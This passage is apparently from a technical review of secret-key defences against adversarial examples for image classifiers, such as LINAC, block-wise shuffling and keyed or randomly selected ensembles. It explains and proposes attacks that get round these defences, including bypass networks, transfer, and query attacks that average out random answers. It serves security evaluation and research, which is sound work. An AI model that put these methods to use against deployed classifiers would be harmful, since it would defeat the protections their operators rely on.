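An implicit neural representation is a small neural network that stores one image. It takes the position p of a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. To store an image x, a computer adjusts the weights φ of the network Φ by gradient descent to reduce

Σₚ ‖Φ_φ(p) − x(p)‖²,

the squared colour error added up over all pixels. Once this is small, the weights are a description of the image, and running the network at every position draws it again.

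Many different sets of weights can draw the same image, and the starting weights decide which set the fitting reaches. The simplest example is an image of one pixel and a network with two weights, a and b. The first gives a hidden value, a, and the second multiplies it to give the brightness, ab. The table shows where small steps of gradient descent end up from three starting points, for a pixel of 0.6 and for the same pixel brightened by 0.031:

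| Starting a and b | Hidden value, pixel 0.6 | Hidden value, pixel 0.631 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.2 | 1.117 | 1.128 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| −1 and −0.2 | −1.117 | −1.128 |

All three networks reproduce the pixel perfectly, but a classifier that reads the hidden value gets a different number from each. Brightening the pixel raises the hidden value in the first two cases and lowers it in the third. So an attacker who knows that the classifier responds to a lower hidden value can't tell whether to brighten or darken the pixel without knowing the starting weights.

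### The algorithm

LINAC keeps those starting weights secret. For a CIFAR-10 image it works as follows:

1. Start a random number generator from a secret 64-bit number, the key.
2. Draw the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each.
3. Shuffle the 1,024 pixel positions, divide them into batches of 32, and take one fitting step on each batch. Ten passes through the image make 320 steps.
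4. Ignore the colours that the network outputs. At each pixel position, record the 256 activations of the middle hidden layer instead.
5. Give the resulting array, 32 by 32 with 256 channels, to a convolutional classifier that the defender trained on images encoded with the same key.

The generator restarts for every image, so all images share the same starting weights and pixel order, and an image always gets the same code. Rusu and colleagues found that the method depends on the shared starting weights. If these weights changed from one image to the next, a hidden unit would represent something different each time and the classifier would have little to learn from.

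The classifier was 93.08% accurate on unaltered images, about four percentage points below an ordinary classifier. It is a very large network, and encoding an image takes about as much computation as running it, so LINAC roughly doubles the defender's computation.

### Why it is harder to bypass than shuffling

A 48 by 48 table of weights was enough to break block-wise shuffling because such a table can represent every possible key exactly. LINAC has no equally simple substitute, because each activation depends on the fitted weights, which depend on every pixel in the image through 320 nonlinear steps.

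The encoding also loses information, because ten passes are too few to reproduce the image precisely. Rusu and colleagues compared images with their reconstructions and found that the errors differ from key to key. In some cases the discarded detail was recognisable as the right class, so the encoder can discard information that an undefended classifier could have used.

Even an attacker with the key would have trouble backpropagating through the encoder. Each fitting step uses a gradient, so backpropagation has to differentiate gradients 320 times in a row. An attacker without the key also can't run the encoder forwards, which rules out ordinary BPDA, and has no correctly encoded images to train an imitation of the encoder on.

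### Attacks without the key

The attacker in Rusu and colleagues' tests has the stolen weights, the training data and every detail of the method except the seed. The most direct attack is to guess it. The researchers tried 100,000 random seeds, measuring the classifier's accuracy on 100 test images for each. Wrong seeds gave an accuracy of about 30% on average and 57% at best. The 57% is probably too high, since the best of 100,000 scores on so few images is partly due to luck.

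There are 1.8 × 10¹⁴ times as many keys as Rusu and colleagues tried. The attacker also can't improve a guess a little at a time, as the swap search did against bit flipping, because two seeds that differ in one bit produce unrelated starting weights. It might be better to ignore the seed and search for the starting weights directly, since gradient descent can adjust those. There are about 270,000 weights, and the search would have to differentiate through the fitting. Rusu and colleagues don't report trying this.

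Their other attacks made adversarial examples on stand-ins and submitted them to the real system:

- **Other keys.** They trained ten LINAC classifiers with the ten best keys from the guessing experiment.
- **BPDA.** They changed the encoder to output its reconstruction of the image instead of the middle layer, which makes the identity a reasonable substitute for its derivative. They trained ten classifiers on such reconstructions, again with the attacker's own keys.
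- **PBA.** They trained a single convolutional layer to take the encoder's place in front of the stolen classifier.

They also transferred examples from an ordinary network and from two public, adversarially trained ones. The table gives the accuracy of the real system. "All four" again combines AutoAttack, two versions of PGD and Square Attack.

| Where the attacker made the images | Square, 8/255 | All four, 8/255 | Square, ℓ2 0.5 | All four, ℓ2 0.5 |
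|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.12% | 81.91% | 88.58% | 86.06% |
| Network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 65.69% | 54.97% | 84.50% | 79.42% |
| Network adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 52.66% | 39.20% | 79.31% | 71.92% |
| Ten LINAC networks, other keys | 75.91% | 75.64% | 84.08% | 83.48% |
| Ten reconstruction networks, BPDA | 69.14% | 51.17% | 83.26% | 71.89% |
| All 23 networks above | 49.76% | 37.04% | 77.68% | 68.41% |
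| PBA pair | 48.59% | 35.32% | 74.70% | 61.23% |

A LINAC network with the wrong key helped the attacker no more than a network without LINAC. Attacks built on any one of the ten wrong-key networks left about 82% accuracy at 8/255, the same as attacks built on the ordinary network. Using all ten together lowered accuracy further, mainly because the attacker had ten times as many attempts at each image.

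PBA was the most effective attack, but at 8/255 it reduced accuracy by only four points more than a much simpler transfer attack. An attacker with no knowledge of the encoder, the weights or the key could download the network adversarially trained for ℓ2, use it to make adversarial examples, and reduce LINAC's accuracy to 39.20%. Under the ℓ2 budget, PBA's lead was almost 11 points.

Read separately, the last two rows make LINAC look stronger than it is, because a real attacker could try both attacks. Some of the images that survive PBA would presumably not survive an attack using one of the 23 networks, so the share that survives everything is at most 35.32% and probably lower. Rusu and colleagues don't give the combined figure.

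The PBA pair classified 95.35% of ordinary test images correctly, two percentage points more than the real system, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Yet a substantial share of the examples that fooled the pair failed on the real system. The bypass layer had evidently learned to produce inputs the classifier could use without imitating LINAC. Plots showing much smoother decision boundaries for the pair than for LINAC fit this explanation.

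The bypass was also a very simple layer, with about 7,000 weights. It processed nine pixels at a time, whereas the encoder's output at each position depends on the whole image. A deeper bypass, or one built like the encoder itself, might approximate the real system more closely. The 35% result comes from one small bypass, so it does not establish the limit of the method.

For the Square Attack columns, the attack queried only the attacker's stand-ins, because Rusu and colleagues, like AprilPyone and Kiya, assumed that the attacker never sees the real system's output for a chosen image. These figures therefore don't show how well LINAC would withstand direct queries.

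### How much of the protection comes from the key

The obvious way to measure the key's contribution would be to give an attacker the key and repeat the attacks. Rusu and colleagues report no such test, so we have to infer the contribution from other experiments.

As Rusu and colleagues point out, the classifier's weights provide no robustness by themselves, since the PBA pair uses those weights and has 0% robust accuracy.

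Fitting a network to each image isn't enough for robustness either. When the network was fitted for 100 passes and the classifier was given the reconstructed image, clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, but BPDA attacks left no robustness. This makes sense because with an accurate fit, every seed leads to nearly the same picture. The key then cancels out, much as a secret shuffle does in a fully connected network. It can matter only through the hidden layer or the errors of an unfinished fit.

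Those errors probably account for some of the ℓ∞ result. In another experiment, Rusu and colleagues varied the number of passes and attacked with PGD examples from the network adversarially trained for ℓ2:

| Passes through the image | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% | 70.65% |
| 10 (standard) | 93.08% | 44.06% | 74.19% |
| 25 | 95.66% | 37.63% | 76.42% |
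| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% | 78.06% |

The key is 64 bits long in every row, yet accuracy at 8/255 falls by 13 points as the fit improves. A rough fit presumably smooths away part of the perturbation, which any blurring filter might do without a secret key. Under the ℓ2 budget, accuracy rises as the fit improves, so lost detail can't explain LINAC's apparent robustness there.

LINAC also obstructs gradients in the ordinary way, and publishing the seed would not change that. The attacker knows the keys of the ten surrogate LINAC networks and can in principle compute any gradient through them. But PGD examples made on any one of them left the real system about 88% accurate, while examples from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it about 83% accurate. With the adversarially trained networks, PGD was the stronger attack. A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is a common sign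 of gradient masking, and Rusu and colleagues suspected vanishing or exploding gradients.

There is also some evidence that the key helps. Heavy JPEG compression, like LINAC, discards detail and has no usable derivative, but it has no secret. In Rusu and colleagues' tests, its strongest setting kept 2.26% accuracy at 8/255, because the attacker could run the compression forwards and use BPDA. An attacker without LINAC's key can't run its forward pass, as the poor results with guessed keys show. The comparison isn't clean, since JPEG compression is also a far simpler operation with an obvious substitute. I think the LINAC figures show that the key has some effect, but nobody can yet say how much.

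### Similar classifiers without a key

Other researchers have built classifiers on implicit neural representations for reasons unrelated to security, mainly compactness. These classifiers usually take the fitted weights as input, whereas LINAC's takes activations. They have no key, so attacks on them give some idea of what the fitting process alone contributes to robustness.

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, gave their attacker full knowledge of such a system, including the fitting procedure. Each image took only ten fitting steps. The table shows accuracy on the two simple image sets they used:

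| Attack | MNIST, 4/256 | MNIST, 32/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| PGD through the whole fit | 94.9% | 80.3% | 79.1% | 48.0% |
| PGD through five steps at a time | 93.9% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8% | 44.0% | 80.8% | 5.0% |
| BPDA | 9.5% | 7.6% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

The attack that followed the gradient through the whole fit did worse than the one that split the calculation into pieces. Shor and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, and say gradient obfuscation explains why the classifiers resisted attack. They also suggest that fitting "scrubs" the image, since a small network learns broad shapes before fine noise. For 3D shapes, which needed 500 fitting steps, they didn't attempt the full gradient, citing memory, time and severe vanishing or exploding gradients. LINAC's 320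 steps are closer to that case than to the ten-step case.

The BPDA row is the most damaging, but it looks strange. Accuracy on MNIST is already near chance at the smallest budget and hardly changes when the budget grows eightfold, whereas a working attack normally gets stronger with a larger budget. The substitute for the encoder was the identity, which needs some adjustment to fit because the encoder turns 784 pixels into 512 numbers. The AutoAttack row is easier to believe and supports the same diagnosis. AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, did far more damage than either PGD attack at the largest budget. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Shor and colleagues still calls these classifiers "inherently robust", which neither row supports.

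In *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (ICML 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues bypassed the fitting, which took about 5,000 steps per image in their systems. They trained a fast network to predict the fitted weights from the image in a single pass, put it in front of the classifier, and ran PGD on the pair. In one version, they also trained the network to match the slopes of the fitting process. They nudged the fitted weights by Δθ, redrew the image to find the resulting change Δx, and trained the network so that changing its input by Δx changed its output by about Δθ. The attack became stronger as they put more emphasis on matching the slopes.

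Accuracy under attack fell from between 35.1% and 48.9% to at most 0.5% across five classifier designs on CIFAR-10. The attacker in this test knows the classifier's architecture and weights but not the starting weights of the fit. Those starting weights are almost exactly what LINAC keeps secret, so the result looks very bad for LINAC.

But those figures are for the stand-in pipeline. Kim and colleagues also took the altered images, fitted them properly with the real starting weights, and gave the results to the classifiers. Much of the attack disappeared:

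| Classifier | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inr2Vec | 89.6% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 32.7% |
| DWS | 88.5% | 21.6% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| NFN | 92.2% | 67.4% | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| NFT | 99.0% | 48.4% | 57.8% | 44.6% |
| ScaleGMN | 97.7% | 73.8% | 56.0% | 50.5% |

LINAC had shown the same gap, with 0% on the PBA pair and 35% on the real system. An attack that defeats a stand-in shows only that the stand-in is fragile. The second table doesn't establish that the real classifiers are robust, because the attack was never corrected against the real fitting. BPDA would make that correction by using the real fitting in the forward pass.

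### What the key-free results imply for LINAC

LINAC's encoder may offer little protection once the key has leaked. An attacker with the seed could encode as many images as needed, train a fast stand-in on the results, and run BPDA with the real encoder in the forward pass and the stand-in in the backward pass. They could also run Square Attack on an exact private copy of the model. Having to fit a network to each image would only slow down each step of these attacks.

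None of this gives the attacker the seed. Kim and colleagues' stand-ins were trained partly on examples of correctly fitted weights, but an attacker without LINAC's key has no correctly encoded images to train on. The attacker can only train a stand-in on class labels, which is PBA. The slope-matching trick isn't available either, because it needs the real fitted weights. The systems also differ, so results from one may not carry over to the other. LINAC's classifier takes an image-like array as input and classifies 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57.8% for the best of Kim and colleagues' classifiers.

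A key-holder attack on LINAC would be fairly easy to set up, because Rusu and colleagues printed their test model's seed in the paper, released its weights and invited others to evaluate it. No direct break seems to have appeared since, but this is weak evidence that LINAC is strong, because few people seem to have tried. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), for instance, tests AI agents on attacking defences from 46 papers, and LINAC isn't among them.

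## Voting among models with different keys: attacks that need no gradient

The tests of LINAC and block-wise shuffling both assumed that the attacker never sees the real system's output for a chosen image. Many deployed systems return that output to anyone. A photo-tagging service, for example, applies its secret key to a user's image, runs the classifier and returns the result, so the attacker doesn't need the key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that query attacks fooled single keyed networks on about 99% of images. To counter these attacks, they trained several networks, each with its own key, and took a vote among their predictions.

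### Estimating a gradient from the answers

In terms of the original pixels, the four-pixel classifier from the section on pixel shuffling has the score 3x₃ − x₁ + 2x₄ − 2x₂. An attacker with neither the key nor the weights can submit the image, brighten x₁ by 0.01 and submit it again. The score falls by 0.01, so the slope for x₁ is −1. Three more queries give slopes of −2, 3 and 2 for x₂, x₃ and x₄. After these five queries, the attacker has the exact gradient and can do as much damage as someone with the key.

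A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,073 queries for each gradient this way. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once in random directions:

∇f(x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Here f is the returned score, σ is a small number, and each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel, with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference in scores divided by 2σ is roughly uᵢ·∇f, the slope in the direction uᵢ. Multiplying this by uᵢ and averaging over the lists gives an estimate of ∇f, because the contributions of other pixels cancel and each pixel's own slope remains. The attacker then runs PGD with the estimate. Against an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05, this attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. *Adversarial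 Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a similar method, SPSA, which uses random entries of +1 and −1.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't estimate a gradient. The ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. It then picks a square at random, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and submits the result to the model. The attack keeps the square if the correct class's lead is smaller than in any earlier query. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

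### Searching with labels alone

A defender can hide the model's scores and return only the top label, but this mostly slows the attack. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model returned the label they wanted. They succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) presents a more economical search along the decision boundary:

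1. Start from any image that the system labels wrongly. Blend it with the original, and use binary search to find the point where the label changes.
2. Submit many copies of that point with small random changes. Add up the changes that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the right one. The total points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. Step in that direction, to the wrong side, and start again from the new image.

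Each round produces an image closer to the original. A secret key doesn't interfere with any of these steps, because the boundary is that of the whole system, including the key.

### Nine models that vote

In AprilPyone and Kiya's ensemble, each network receives images shuffled with a different key. The ensemble outputs the label with the most votes, but users see the class probabilities of only one network, the "front-end". The front-end shuffles pixels within 16 by 16 blocks, and the other networks shuffle them within 2 by 2 blocks.

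They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Square Attack had 2,000 queries. NATTACK, which learns a distribution of images likely to fool the classifier, ran 100 rounds with 300 samples each, or 30,000 queries. SPSA ran up to 100 rounds with a batch of 256, which comes to 51,200 queries if each direction takes two. The last three columns show how often each attack succeeded on images that the system had got right:

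| System | Accuracy, no attack | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.45% | 100.00% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
| One key, whole image shuffled | 65.16% | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
| One key, 4 by 4 blocks | 91.84% | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Adversarial training (a fast version) | 83.80% | 33.47% | 40.06% | 33.50% |
| Nine keys, all 2 by 2 blocks | 95.38% | 58.33% | 9.21% | 11.32% |
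| Nine keys, 16 by 16 front-end | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

A single key gave no protection. With nine networks, accuracy was 86.97% under SPSA, 94.59% under NATTACK and 93.56% under Square Attack. Three networks did nearly as well, at 83.69%, 92.14% and 90.59% respectively.

The vote looks very effective, but AprilPyone and Kiya report no attack adapted to it. The probabilities come from the front-end, while eight other networks cast most of the votes. An attacker who follows those probabilities learns how to fool only one of the nine voters and must rely on the result transferring to the rest. The table fits this explanation, since SPSA's success rate rose from 8.90% to 58.33% when the front-end used the same block size as the others. Square Attack also stops as soon as it succeeds, so if it used the front-end's probabilities, its images would have barely crossed that network's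 decision boundary. The Geneva group's Carlini–Wagner tests had shown that such images transfer badly.

An attacker can adapt by ignoring the probabilities and following the voted label. The vote is deterministic, so a label-only search such as HopSkipJump applies to it unchanged. Publishing one network's probabilities also has a drawback for honest users. A single network with 16 by 16 blocks reached only 73.51% accuracy in earlier tests, so the front-end's top-ranked class probably differs from the voted label on about a fifth of images.

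*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), from the same laboratory, came close to the missing test. It averaged the outputs of four keyed networks and let the attacker see the average. Accuracy under Square Attack was 1.54%, compared with 0.43% for one keyed network. This ensemble used different networks from the 2020 one and averaged instead of voting, but the result suggests that the 2020 ensemble was robust because of the misleading probabilities, not the number of keys.

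### Choosing the models at random

For their own defence, Iijima and colleagues train four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Each model is trained on images shuffled within 16 by 16 blocks under its own key. To make the answers unpredictable, the system picks three or four of the models at random for every query and averages their outputs. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run here without the keys.

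| Dataset | System | No attack | APGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | One key | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four keys, fixed | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four keys, random choice | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five keys, random choice | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |
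| ImageNet | Four keys, fixed | 79.82% | 79.83% | 7.37% | 7.37% |
| ImageNet | Four keys, random choice | 79.75% | 79.76% | 67.01% | 66.33% |

Iijima and colleagues concluded that their system beat the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, where the top CIFAR-10 model scored 71.07%. But *RobustBench* (2020) treats an AutoAttack score as possibly unreliable whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The gap for their system is about 22 points. In the case that prompted the rule, restarting Square Attack 30 times cut a model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

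The attack was not adapted to random selection either. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes a separate version for randomised classifiers, in which Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 answers. Iijima and colleagues ran the four attacks of the ordinary version, in which Square Attack makes 5,000 queries and uses a single answer to decide whether to keep each change, and they report no averaging.

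Suppose that the four networks give the correct class scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average of all four is 0.75, and leaving out one network at a time gives 0.70, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80. The attacker may therefore get any of five scores for the same image. If an early query returns 0.70, Square Attack will then accept only changes that score below 0.70. A square that lowers every network's score by 0.03 brings the attack closer to success, but only one of the five possible scores is now below 0.70. If the five are equally likely, the attack rejects the square four times out of five.

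An earlier paper on the same design, *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), shows that random selection makes adversarial examples harder to find but removes few of them. When the attacker had all four keys, APGD succeeded on 99.90% of CIFAR-10 images despite the random selection. Square Attack succeeded on only 22.21%, compared with 98.43% when the selection was fixed.

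The design is more useful if some of the keys leak. When the attacker had one of the four keys, APGD succeeded on 2.73% of images. With two keys, it succeeded on 71.74%, compared with 97.25% against the fixed ensemble.

### Averaging out the random choice

Random selection adds fresh randomness, as random resizing does, and an attacker can average over it in the same way, this time with queries. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.002, so the true slope is −0.2, and that random selection adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every answer. The attacker submits one copy of the image with the pixel 0.01 brighter and another with it 0.01 darker, then divides the difference in scores by 0.02. Subtracting two noisy answers gives an error of √2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014, which becomes 0.71 after the division, more than three times the size of the slope.

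If the attacker submits each version k times and averages, the error is 0.71/√k. For errors that follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Repeats (k) | Queries | Typical error in the slope | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 61% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.35 | 71% |
| 25 | 50 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.07 | 99.8% |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries. The attacker rarely needs the accuracy in the last row, because some of the error averages out over PGD's many small steps.

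Iijima and colleagues' ensemble should be much easier to average than this, because four networks allow only five selections. An attacker can repeat a query until all five answers have appeared, which takes about 11 queries on average if they are equally likely. The mean of the four three-network answers is exactly the four-network answer, so the attacker can remove the randomness. The attacker can also work out each network's own scores by subtraction. Running Square Attack this way would take about 57,000 queries instead of 5,000, and would target the fixed ensemble that fell to 1.54%. Five networks allow 16 selections, which is still very few. This attack follows from the arithmetic and assumes that the system returns unrounded averages. Neither paper tests it, and no independent test of the ensemble seems to have appeared.

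Returning only labels would prevent that calculation, but label-only attacks can handle randomness too. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers, including answers drawn from a set of different classifiers. On MNIST, flipping 5% of the labels at random made HopSkipJump's perturbations almost four times as large (0.022 instead of 0.006). PopSkipJump estimates the noise at each stage and repeats queries only as needed. Its perturbations stayed at 0.006 even with 10% of labels flipped, for about 37% more queries than HopSkipJump used. The increase is modest because, by the paper's formula, estimating the direction across the boundary takes 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many queries when each label is wrong with probability ν. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% and four times at 25%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that several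 existing randomised defences added almost no robustness to label-only attacks.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested attackers who averaged five or ten answers. Averaging weakened the randomised defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but adding noise to a network's internal features still gave better protection than the alternatives tested. Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial service that charged $2.40 per thousand, so 57,000 queries for one image would cost about $137. That might deter an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial examples rather than one.

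Tests of randomised classifiers without keys also give reason to distrust high robustness scores. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that AutoAttack, even when it averaged over ten draws, was far weaker than an attack designed for these defences. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies systems that pick a network at random from a set with known weights. These had looked more robust than ordinary adversarially trained networks under adapted PGD, but a better attack showed that they were less robust.

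### One key per device on ImageNet

In 2023, MaungMaung and colleagues defended a public vision transformer by retraining it for each key, without voting or random selection. With full retraining and 4 by 4 blocks, the defended model's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images was only 1.7 points below the undefended network's 85.10%, and it resisted transferred examples well. An earlier keyed ResNet50 reached only 75.69% on unaltered images, though the transformer is also a much larger network.

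The attacks in those tests did not query the defended network. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but the testers ran it entirely on the attacker's own networks and then submitted the finished images. The best available evidence on a direct query attack comes from Iijima and colleagues' single keyed transformer, which kept 0.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Direct queries matter because the group designed the defence for phones and cars, which their owners can query as often as they like. Giving each device its own key also takes a lot of computation. Full retraining took 15 hours per key on four high-end graphics cards. LoRA took 20 hours on one card, but it had failed against guessed keys.

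MaungMaung and colleagues left the same gap when they tested the group's other 2023 design, which picks secret layers at random. They never averaged over the deployed system's answers.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a more limited claim for a key. It proposes encrypting a file's bytes with AES, a standard cipher, before classification. It uses ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks identically and so leaves the classifier some patterns to learn from. A mode that hides those repetitions hurt performance too much. The paper claims that having the open-source detector gives an attacker no advantage against a private, keyed version. It explicitly does not claim to stop every transferred example, since attacks made on unrelated models might still work.

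## What a secret key changes and what it leaves unchanged

Random resizing and block-wise shuffling both apply a random transformation to an image before the model classifies it. The attacker knows the distribution the transformation is drawn from, but not which one is in use. Random resizing draws a new transformation for every image, while block-wise shuffling draws one before training and keeps it. This difference changes the attacker's problem and sometimes makes it much harder.

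### The two attack problems

Let x be an image with label y, δ a change within the perturbation budget, and L the loss. Without a key, the defence draws a transformation t from a known distribution T for each image, and one classifier f handles every draw. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

E_{t∼T}[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ].

With a key, the defender draws k once, trains a classifier f_k on images transformed by t_k, and uses that pair from then on. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

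L(f_k(t_k(x + δ)), y), for one fixed k that the attacker doesn't know.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) works without a key because it optimises a change to the input for its average effect over the defence's random draws. The next draw comes from the same distribution, so a change that fools the classifier f on 90% of draws has a 90% chance of fooling it next time.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can also average over possible keys. The easier of two ways to do this is to keep the stolen classifier f_k and guess keys for the transformation. AprilPyone and Kiya tried this with little success, because f_k barely works under a wrong key.

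The expensive way is to train a new classifier for every guessed key k′ and maximise

E_{k′}[ L(f_{k′}(t_{k′}(x + δ)), y) ].

Every term in the average now describes a working classifier, and the deployed classifier is one more draw from the same distribution. A change that fools 40% of these classifiers therefore has a 40% chance of fooling the deployed one. This is the same method as EOT, except that each draw requires training a classifier. A fixed key doesn't rule out averaging, so it helps only if classifiers trained under different keys have different weaknesses.

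Suppose the gradients under different keys have nothing in common. A classifier labels an image correctly while its score is positive, and the score starts at 0.04. Changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ adds ±δ₁ ± δ₂ to the score, and the key determines the two signs. If each pixel can change by at most 0.031, an attacker who knows the signs can lower the score by 0.062 and succeed. An attacker who doesn't know them gets no help from the average gradient over the four keys, which is zero, and any choice of δ₁ and δ₂ works for at most one key in four. If there were ten such pixels and the attacker had to get every sign right, a guess would have a one in 1,024 chance of success.

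Real keyed classifiers fall between these extremes. Copies of the sign-flipping system with other keys were similar enough to the original that PGD examples made on them cut its accuracy from 84% to 39%. An attack using ten LINAC networks with other keys was less effective, leaving the real LINAC system at 76% accuracy.

The attacker can also avoid averaging over keys. Rusu and colleagues point out that most effective attacks need to approximate the target's output for any input the attacker chooses. An attacker can regain this ability in several ways:

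- **A learned bypass**, as in Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), replaces t_k with a small network that makes the stolen f_k classify ordinary images correctly. The attacker needs the weights and some labelled images.
- **Transfer** replaces the whole keyed system with the attacker's own network. It needs only training data, but works only as far as the two networks share weaknesses.
- **Queries** evaluate the real system, key included. The attacker needs its answers and nothing else.

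### The cases compared

| Defence | When the randomness is drawn | Classifier trained for that draw | What the attacker lacks | Attack that applies | What remains once the secret is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Never | No draw | Nothing | BPDA | There is no secret |
| Random resizing | For each image | No | The next draw | EOT | No protection |
| Activation pruning | For each pass | No | The next draws | BPDA (EOT broke only a mistakenly weakened copy) | No protection |
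| DiffPure | For each image | No | The next draw | Averaging with corrected gradients | Some robustness |
| Whole-image shuffling | Once, before training | Yes | Key and weights | Queries | An ordinary network with exact gradients |
| Sign flipping | Once, before training | Yes | Keys and weights | Transfer from a copy with other keys | Ordinary networks with exact gradients |
| Block-wise shuffling | Once, before training | Yes | Key | PBA or queries | An ordinary network with exact gradients |
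| LINAC | Once, before training | Yes | Key | PBA and transfer, both partly successful | Unknown, because nobody has reported a test |
| Random choice among keyed models | Keys once, choice for each query | Yes, for the keys | Keys and choice | Queries with averaging (untested) | Almost nothing |

Taran and colleagues called the key an "information advantage", which is accurate as long as the attacker has neither the weights nor any answers from the system. Stolen weights, however, contain enough information to identify the key. LINAC classifies 93% of images correctly with the right seed, while the best of 100,000 wrong seeds scored 57%. If no wrong seed does better than that, the chance that a given wrong seed gets at least 85% of 500 test images right is below 10⁻³⁹. 500 labelled images would therefore almost certainly be enough to identify the right seed among the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible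 ones. Once the weights leak, LINAC's seed stays secret only because trying every seed would take too long.

### Is a key just a private model?

A sceptic can object that the transformation and the classifier form a single function, and that hiding any part of it denies the attacker exact gradients. On this view, a key is a roundabout way of keeping the model private. Several results support the objection. In a fully connected network, a secret shuffle of the input has the same effect as starting from different random weights. In MaungMaung and colleagues' repair of block-wise shuffling, the shuffle merges into a secret first layer that could have provided the same secrecy alone. When Taran and colleagues tested transferred adversarial examples, a second network with no key made fewer errors than the shuffled network.

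The reply comes from cryptography, where a small secret protects a system whose design is public. A defender can keep a 64-bit seed in a protected chip and the much larger weights on an ordinary disk, so a thief may get the weights without the seed. Carlini and colleagues still require that the defender can easily replace such a secret and that queries don't reveal it. AprilPyone and Kiya say their key meets both conditions, because the defender can replace it by retraining the model and nobody can extract it from the training data or the model.

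Replacing a leaked key is slow if the model must be retrained, which took 15 hours per key for MaungMaung and colleagues' ImageNet transformer. A company with a private, unkeyed model can also retrain it from a new random start after a leak. A key is therefore easier to replace than a private model only if the old weights can stay in use.

A new key also has to make old attacks useless. Adversarial examples made under the old key may still fool the retrained classifier, whereas a leaked encryption key doesn't help anyone read messages sent under an independent new one. MaungMaung and colleagues' tests with a guessed key measure this risk, since an attacker who retrains the public network under a known key is in much the same position as one who holds the leaked, outdated model. Fully retrained transformers were good at resisting examples made with a guessed key. Networks retrained with LoRA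 and 16 by 16 blocks were almost always fooled, so changing their key would have stopped almost none of the old attacks.

Key extraction is a worse problem. AprilPyone and Kiya's own swap search extracted a useful part of the bit-flipping key from the stolen weights, and PBA broke shuffling without extracting the key. A good classifier labels ordinary images the same way under any key, so querying it with them reveals little about the key. But query attacks search near the decision boundary, where the label does depend on the key. An attacker can also find an adversarial example there without learning the key, so even a key that nobody can extract doesn't make the classifier secure.

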